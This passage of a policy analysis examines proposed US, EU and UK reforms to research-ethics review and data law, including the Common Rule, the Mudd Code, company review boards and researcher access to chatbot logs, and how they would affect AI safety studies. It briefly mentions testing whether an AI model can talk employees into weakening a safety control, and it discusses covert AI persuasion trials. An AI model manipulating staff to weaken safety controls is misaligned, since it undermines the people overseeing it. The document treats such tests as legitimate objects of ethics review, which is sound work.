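The effect of wider exemptions depends on wording that nobody outside the government has seen. The current exemption for harmless interventions requires the study to be brief. If HHS dropped that condition, an eight-week trial of a slanted chatbot might qualify, as long as participants had agreed to possible deception. If HHS instead dropped the requirement that participants agree beforehand, researchers might be able to experiment on people who had not agreed to take part, without review by an ethics board. Universities could keep stricter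 policies in either case.

Critics have focused on a different part of the plan. In *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, Gill (2026) objects to HHS's proposal to clarify "undue influence", the improper pressure that can make someone agree to a study. A doctor who recruits their own patients may exert it without threatening anyone. Gill sees the plan as an attempt to free private industry from rules that protect vulnerable people. HHS argues that the current rules, if left unchanged, can impede scientific progress and participants' safety.

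In *Do you trust the Trump regime to rewrite the ethical standards* (2026), the activists butterchurn and Adaptive Arachnid fear for immigration detainees, prisoners, nursing-home residents, people on Medicaid and children. The history they recount, including Tuskegee, is good reason to read any new definition closely. But the health department protects prisoners and children in separate parts of its regulations, and the announced plan covers only the Common Rule. People in nursing homes and on Medicaid have no such part, so a weaker definition of undue influence could matter more for them.

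In a Hebrew article on the administration's plans for human research, Blizovsky (2026) warns against concluding from the announcement that informed consent is about to disappear. The article also reports that HHS acknowledges the risks that some studies would get less oversight and that institutions might apply the new rule differently.

Defining undue influence would affect AI experiments on a company's own staff. An AI company testing whether its model can talk employees into weakening a safety control would be asking people whose careers depend on the company to take part. A clearer definition could help a review board require that managers never learn who refused, but a narrower one could let the company ignore the pressure employees may feel to agree.

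### What happened after the last revision

The previous revision took general effect in 2019. Tsan studied its effects using audits from the 107 to 109 veterans' medical centres that did research on people. Between 2016 and 2024, the share of active studies that were exempt rose from 6.1% to 21.9%. The share of audited studies that needed repeated review while under way fell from 83.2% to 46.9%. The revision therefore seems to have considerably reduced the burden on researchers.

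Tsan also concludes that it appeared to weaken protection. Three of five measures got worse. Consent documents were missing or unsigned more often, researchers more often lacked permission to use health information, and a few continued working after their approval had lapsed. The other two measures, serious unexpected harms related to research and studies done without the required approval, showed no significant trend.

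The data are weak evidence that the revision caused this. Auditors found 29 missing or unsigned consent documents among 89,024 in 2016 and 84 among 71,724 in 2024, but they had already found 85 among 82,849 in 2018, before the revision took effect. The yearly number of studies that continued during a lapse never exceeded three, and it had also reached three in 2018. Missing permissions to use health information became more common after the revision, but there was no comparison group, and the rate was highest in 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting hospitals.

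The audits may also have missed some harm. One measure counts only serious events that an IRB judged related to research, and IRBs usually don't follow exempt studies. So the results don't show that wider exemptions are safe.

In an interview with Kusterbeck, Tsan recommends that institutions audit their studies every year and find out why any measure has worsened. HHS could attach a similar condition to new exemptions. A university might, for instance, check a random 5% of its exempt chatbot studies to see whether the chatbots stayed on harmless subjects. Researchers could still start quickly, and the university would learn whether it was exempting the right studies.

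### The Mudd Code

Morris and colleagues want to change how boards behave rather than which studies they review. They propose ten principles called the Mudd Code, after the auditorium in which they first presented them:

- Boards record their discussions and let the public watch them, live or soon afterwards.
- They finish reviews quickly, in about three weeks.
- Reviewers sign their comments.
- Researchers rate the board, which publishes yearly figures such as how long approval takes.
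- The board justifies every demand by one of the Belmont principles (autonomy, beneficence or justice) and drops any demand it can't justify.
- It follows participants' informed wishes whenever possible.
- It balances risk against the value of the science instead of trying to remove all risk.
- It does not hold up practices below a published threshold of minimal risk.
- It consults experts in the field when its own members lack the knowledge to judge what is normal there.
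- It does not reassess science that other experts have already reviewed.

They would also add a science advocate to every board to argue for the value of the research. A board already includes someone with scientific concerns, but that member isn't required to argue for the study.

The case for the code rests mostly on anecdotes. Peggy Mason, who co-wrote it, wanted to test the nerves of students struck by lightning on a hiking trip. The students would be on campus only briefly, and approval never came. Mason also worked with Kim, a law-school graduate who can't feel touch or pain. Kim wanted scientific papers to use her name, but a board insisted on calling her "AA", which is hard to defend as respect for her autonomy.

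Another author, Lee Jussim, faced three investigations over six months after someone complained about "biased" questions in a survey of academics' political views. Researchers studying political persuasion by AI could easily draw similar complaints, because their chatbots have to argue for positions that some participants find offensive.

Morris and colleagues chose these cases to support their argument, so the cases don't show how often boards overreach. They also cite an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which volunteers acted as review boards. When the researchers reduced the number of unethical proposals, the volunteers kept rejecting about the same percentage, apparently by expanding their idea of what was unethical. A real board that sees few dangerous studies might likewise start to consider a ten-minute conversation about taxes dangerous, although the volunteers had less knowledge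 and less at stake than real reviewers.

Several of the principles would help AI safety research. A three-week limit would matter most for teams whose models soon become outdated. Published figures would show how often boards delay or refuse studies, though not how many researchers never applied. Boards that had to name the principle behind each demand would find it hard to justify delaying a harmless survey for months.

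Other principles fit this field less well. If a board publishes its discussion of a covert persuasion trial soon after the meeting, participants could read about the deception before the trial ends. A public discussion of an uplift trial could reveal which steps in making a biological weapon are hardest for beginners. The code would need exceptions that let boards delay or withhold such details.

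The minimal-risk threshold is a bigger problem. Morris and colleagues suggest treating risk as effectively nonexistent if it is no greater than that of everyday social, commercial or political contact. People meet liars online every day, so the Zurich team could have used this standard to defend its invented trauma survivors. The principle of autonomy weighs against that defense, because nobody had asked the Reddit users what they wanted. Autonomy is "paramount" in the code, so it should probably take precedence, but Morris and colleagues don't discuss such a case.

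A ban on reassessing the science could also prevent boards from asking useful questions. Suppose a grant panel approves a study of persuasive bots that use false identities. To decide whether the deception is justified, a board has to ask whether the researchers need those identities, which is a scientific question.

Institutions could adopt the code without any change in the law, but the government is moving away from one part of it. According to PRIM&R, HHS has proposed that boards no longer submit member lists when they register. This would save some paperwork but give outsiders one less way to find out who reviews research.

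### Review boards for company experiments

The Mudd Code would not help people whom companies study without any review board. In 2013, the year before the Facebook experiment appeared in PNAS, the law professor Ryan Calo proposed that companies set up "consumer subject review boards", small internal committees with members from different fields. The boards would check experiments on customers against principles set in advance, much as an IRB does for research participants.

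A review board could not examine every product test, since a large technology company may start about 40 each working day. An AI company could send its board only tests on teenagers and tests that might affect users' emotions, beliefs or dependence on the chatbot. That rule would have required review for a test of a more flattering ChatGPT but not for a test of a button's colour.

If the board reviewed only tests, a company could avoid review by releasing the flattering version to everyone without testing it, which would expose more people and produce less evidence. So the board should review the change whether the company plans to test it or release it. This would make the board much more powerful than an IRB, and companies are unlikely to accept it voluntarily.

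The committee members might also lack independence, since the company would pay them and could replace them. A partial remedy is to have independent academics chair the committee, as they did for the one that approved Google DeepMind's manipulation study. The company could also publish a short account of each decision after the test ends. Outsiders would then learn that a test on teenagers had taken place, even if the company kept the results secret.

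Companies that already have ethics staff would probably lose little research. Small companies might run fewer tests or jointly pay for one board.

### Asking online communities first

After the Reddit experiment, Zurich's ethics committee promised to consult online communities before experiments on them. This would help protect the trust between a forum's members, and it would take little effort, since a team could start by writing to the moderators.

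Moderators can't consent for everyone who posts. On a forum with millions of users, most people have never chosen the moderators or spoken to them. Consulting moderators therefore works better as an addition to individual consent, or as one condition for waiving it, than as a replacement.

Studying only communities that agree to an experiment could also bias the evidence, because they may be better run and more alert to bots than those that refuse. And a forum whose members are easy to manipulate has a reason to keep researchers out. A study of cooperative forums might then make covert AI persuasion look less effective than it is elsewhere.

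Researchers can give communities a reason to agree by studying a problem the moderators already have. A forum that is fighting spam bots might welcome a test of whether members can recognise them. The moderators could announce that some AI accounts will appear over the next six months, without saying which or when, and let members opt out. This would make members more suspicious than usual, but they would know about the experiment before it began.

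### Volunteers who agree to undisclosed tests

Each volunteer on a standing panel would join for a set period, such as a year, and consent to the possibility that researchers might test them without telling them when or how. Researchers would tell volunteers beforehand which topics were off limits and explain each test once it was over. Volunteers could leave at any time.

A standing panel would enroll people willing to join studies involving deception and run covert trials on them, making it much harder for them to guess when a trial is taking place. Prolific already knows which of its users are willing to join such studies, and Velez and colleagues have run a covert trial for eight weeks.

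Panel members would be suspicious, but researchers could measure how much this matters. Suppose a covert chatbot argues with 2,000 members while another 2,000 use an ordinary one, and researchers later ask everyone whether they think they were in a test. If 30% of each group say yes, members were suspicious in general but couldn't recognise the persuasion. If 70% of the first group and 30% of the second say yes, many members noticed it.

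A panel could also help answer questions that don't involve deception. Members could let researchers link their chats over many months and compare the chats with what happened in their lives, which Sharma and colleagues could not do with Claude's ordinary users.

The panel would still need ethics review. A year-long test is too long for the current exemption, so a board would have to approve leaving out some of the information participants usually get. It could do so only if the risk was minimal, which rules out tests that try to recruit members to violence or talk them out of taking a medicine. People who agree to be deceived may also be more confident or less concerned about privacy than others. People in a crisis should probably not join.

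A panel member can't consent for anyone else, but if an AI account argues with a member on a public forum, other people will read the argument and may join in. Researchers could avoid this by running tests in private chats or on a forum built for the panel.

### A shared board for independent researchers

Several organisations could jointly fund a review board that specialises in AI, so that non-profits and independent researchers don't each need their own. Its members would know what a jailbreak is and why they can't approve a model's answers word for word, so they would need less time for each application.

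Institutions already rely on one another's review decisions. The previous revision of the Common Rule requires most federally supported studies at several US sites to use a single IRB. A university that accepts another university's decision about a drug trial could also accept a specialist board's decision about a chatbot study, though it would want an agreement on who is responsible if something goes wrong.

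For privately funded work outside the federal rule, a shared board could also consider people whom an IRB tends to overlook. It could ask what happens if an agent contacts a stranger on the live internet. It could also ask whether publishing the results of an uplift trial would help an attacker, a question the Common Rule excludes from IRB review.

The main risk is that a board paid by AI safety organisations would approve too much because its members want the research to happen. Funders could give the board a fixed yearly grant rather than a fee per study, so that researchers can't take their money to a more lenient board. The board could also publish summaries of its decisions, including refusals. These summaries would give other teams precedents to follow and provide some of the missing evidence about rejected studies.

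### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The most important proposed reform of data law is the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission put forward in November 2025. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a package meant to reduce companies' compliance costs, with promised savings of €5 billion by 2029. A separate part, which postponed deadlines in the AI Act, has been law since July 2026 (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The changes to the GDPR are still under negotiation.

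The Commission's original proposal contained several changes that matter for research on conversations:

- Information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if someone else could.
- The GDPR would define scientific research, and the definition would include work with a commercial aim. The work would have to follow ethical standards and aim to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing.
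- An organisation that reuses data it collected itself could skip notifying people individually if the purpose is research and notification would take disproportionate effort.
- Companies could rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI.
- They could process some sensitive data that remained in an AI system's data despite efforts to keep it out.

In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the new definition of personal data, which in their view went further than the court rulings it was supposed to reflect. They were more favourable to the research changes. They saw no need for a special clause on legitimate interest, because companies can already rely on legitimate interest for AI in some cases.

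On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed on their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They would keep the existing definition of personal data and add wording on pseudonymisation, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the new wording is meant to set standards for organisations that process such data.

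The member states kept the idea of a clause on AI. KIberblick describes a new article that would let companies rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when they develop or operate an AI system or model. Many companies already do this, but its legality is disputed, and the article would settle the matter in their favour.

Privacy groups and businesses dislike the result for opposite reasons. noyb's *AI* (2026) says the change creates "massive loopholes for AI", and Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) also describes it as a loss for data protection. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, complains that the member states are retreating from simplification. The change is not final yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and must then reach an agreement with the member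 states.

For safety research, whether the definition of personal data changes matters more than the clause on AI. Under the Commission's proposal, a university that receives chats with codes in place of names would have had a stronger argument that the GDPR doesn't apply to it. Under the member states' version, it would still have to rely on *EDPS v SRB* and show that it can't realistically identify anyone. That version is better for users, but it leaves the university with the same uncertainty.

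The clause on AI would help a company that studies its own model's activations. Looking for the cause of a dangerous answer is plausibly part of developing or operating a model, so the company would have a clearer legal basis for using real conversations. An outside laboratory that only studies a published model might find it harder to argue that it is developing or operating one, though it could present the work as research.

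Sensitive data would remain an obstacle for both. The Commission's exception was for sensitive data that a developer had tried to keep out, so it would not help a researcher who deliberately searches chats for signs of self-harm. To make such studies easier, lawmakers would have to write an exception for safety research, with conditions such as independent review and a secure place to work.

### The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act

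The UK has already changed its version of the GDPR. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, research counts as scientific if it can reasonably be described as scientific, whether it is public or private, commercial or not. People can consent to an area of research before its exact purpose is known, provided this fits recognised ethical standards.

The British definition of scientific research makes it easier for a company to claim that unpublished safety work is research. It doesn't mention openness or independence, which the EDPB's draft guidelines for the EU give weight to. A regulator could still decide that a study can't reasonably be described as scientific if it only helps managers choose between two products.

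The Act also lets an organisation that collected data from people reuse it for research without notifying each of them, if notifying them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The organisation must still protect them in other ways, such as by publishing a notice. A chatbot company that can email its users would struggle to use this exception, but a team that kept no contact details, to protect people who donated their chats, would have a better case.

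British law already allowed researchers to use sensitive data without consent if the research was in the public interest and had safeguards. So a study of self-harm in chats may face fewer legal obstacles in the UK than in some EU countries. But users lose some control, because they may never hear about a study they would have objected to.

None of this gives outside researchers access to a company's data, but the Act also lets ministers make regulations requiring online services to share information with independent researchers who study online safety. Ministers would have to decide which researchers qualify and what companies must hand over. The power applies to services under the Online Safety Act, which Parliament wrote mainly for search engines and platforms where users share content, so a private conversation with a chatbot may fall outside it.

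### Letting outsiders study private chats

The EU has a stronger access law for large platforms. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain private data from very large platforms and search engines to study serious risks to society. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and will make their results free to read. If they qualify, the regulator orders the company to provide access, in a secure environment if necessary.

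The law applies only to services that the Commission has designated, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A chatbot built into a designated platform, such as Grok on X, is the easiest case. A standalone chatbot is harder to classify. OpenAI has reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature. But if the Commission designated that feature as a search engine, OpenAI could argue that researchers are entitled only to data about searches, not to a user's conversation about being lonely.

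Article 40 also excludes many of the people who currently lack access. Researchers without an institution can't get private data through it, and neither can those whose questions have no connection to risks in the EU.

Lawmakers could extend the same arrangement to chatbots. Researchers would send code to a secure system run by the company or a trusted third party, where it would run on the chats. Only results that passed a privacy check would leave the system. This would go further than Anthropic's pilot, which gave outsiders only summaries.

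Reading even a few chats inside such a system would make the results much more reliable. In the earlier example, a classifier flags 760 severe cases and 1,000 harmless chats in a million. An auditor who sees only the total would report 1,760 severe cases. If the auditor could read a random 200 of the flagged chats, about 86 would be severe, and the auditor could estimate that the true number was probably between 640 and 880.

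Those 200 users would lose some privacy, since a stranger would read something they wrote in confidence. The system could reduce the harm by removing names first, recording everything the auditor opens, and banning any attempt to identify people. Companies could also ask users in advance whether outside auditors may read their chats.

Access of this kind would not settle which law permits the use of sensitive data, but an access law could, by stating that approved audits are in the public interest and listing the safeguards. Without such a provision, a company could cite the GDPR to refuse access, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was protecting its users or itself.

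### How the reforms would affect four studies

The table shows what each reform would change for a covert persuasion trial, an uplift trial, an outside audit of a company's chats, and interpretability research on users' messages. The entries for the Common Rule and the Digital Omnibus could change with the final wording.

| Reform | Covert persuasion trial | Uplift trial | Outside audit of chat logs | Interpretability on user text | Protection lost or gained |
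|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Rule revision | May exempt mild trials; strangers still can't consent | May speed up changes of model; cost and biosafety remain | Less paperwork at most; access remains | Little change; data law remains | Lost: some outside scrutiny |
| Mudd Code | Faster review; early publicity could expose the trial | Faster review; some details must stay secret | Faster review; access remains | Faster review; access remains | Gained: openness. Lost: some power to question a design |
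| Company review boards | Adds a check on tests of users; outsiders still can't run them | Adds a check where a company has none; cost remains | No access, but possibly a public list of tests | Adds a check on how staff use chats; data law remains | Gained: review for users |
| Asking communities first | Removes the moderators' main objection; individual consent remains | No effect | No effect on private chats | No effect on private chats | Gained: a say for the community |
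| Volunteer panel | Solves consent for mild tests; serious harm stays off limits | Makes recruiting easier; cost remains | Supplies donated chats; other users stay out of reach | Supplies text with consent; volunteers may be unusual | Gained: consent before deception |
| Shared board | Gives independent teams a reviewer; a waiver is still hard to get | Adds expertise on misuse; cost remains | Gives independent teams a reviewer; access remains | Gives independent teams a reviewer; data law remains | Gained: review where there was none |
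| Digital Omnibus | Little change; consent to the experiment remains | Little change | May ease reuse for research; access and sensitive data remain | Clearer legal basis for companies; sensitive data remain | Lost: some control over personal data |
| UK Act | Little change; consent to the experiment remains | Little change | Could lead to access; ministers must first make regulations | Easier to qualify as research; access remains | Lost: individual notice in some cases |
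| Secure outside access | Shows existing persuasion; can't test its cause | Little change | Removes the main obstacle; sensitive data need a legal exception | Possible if the system also provides the model's internals | Lost: some privacy. Gained: independent checks on companies |
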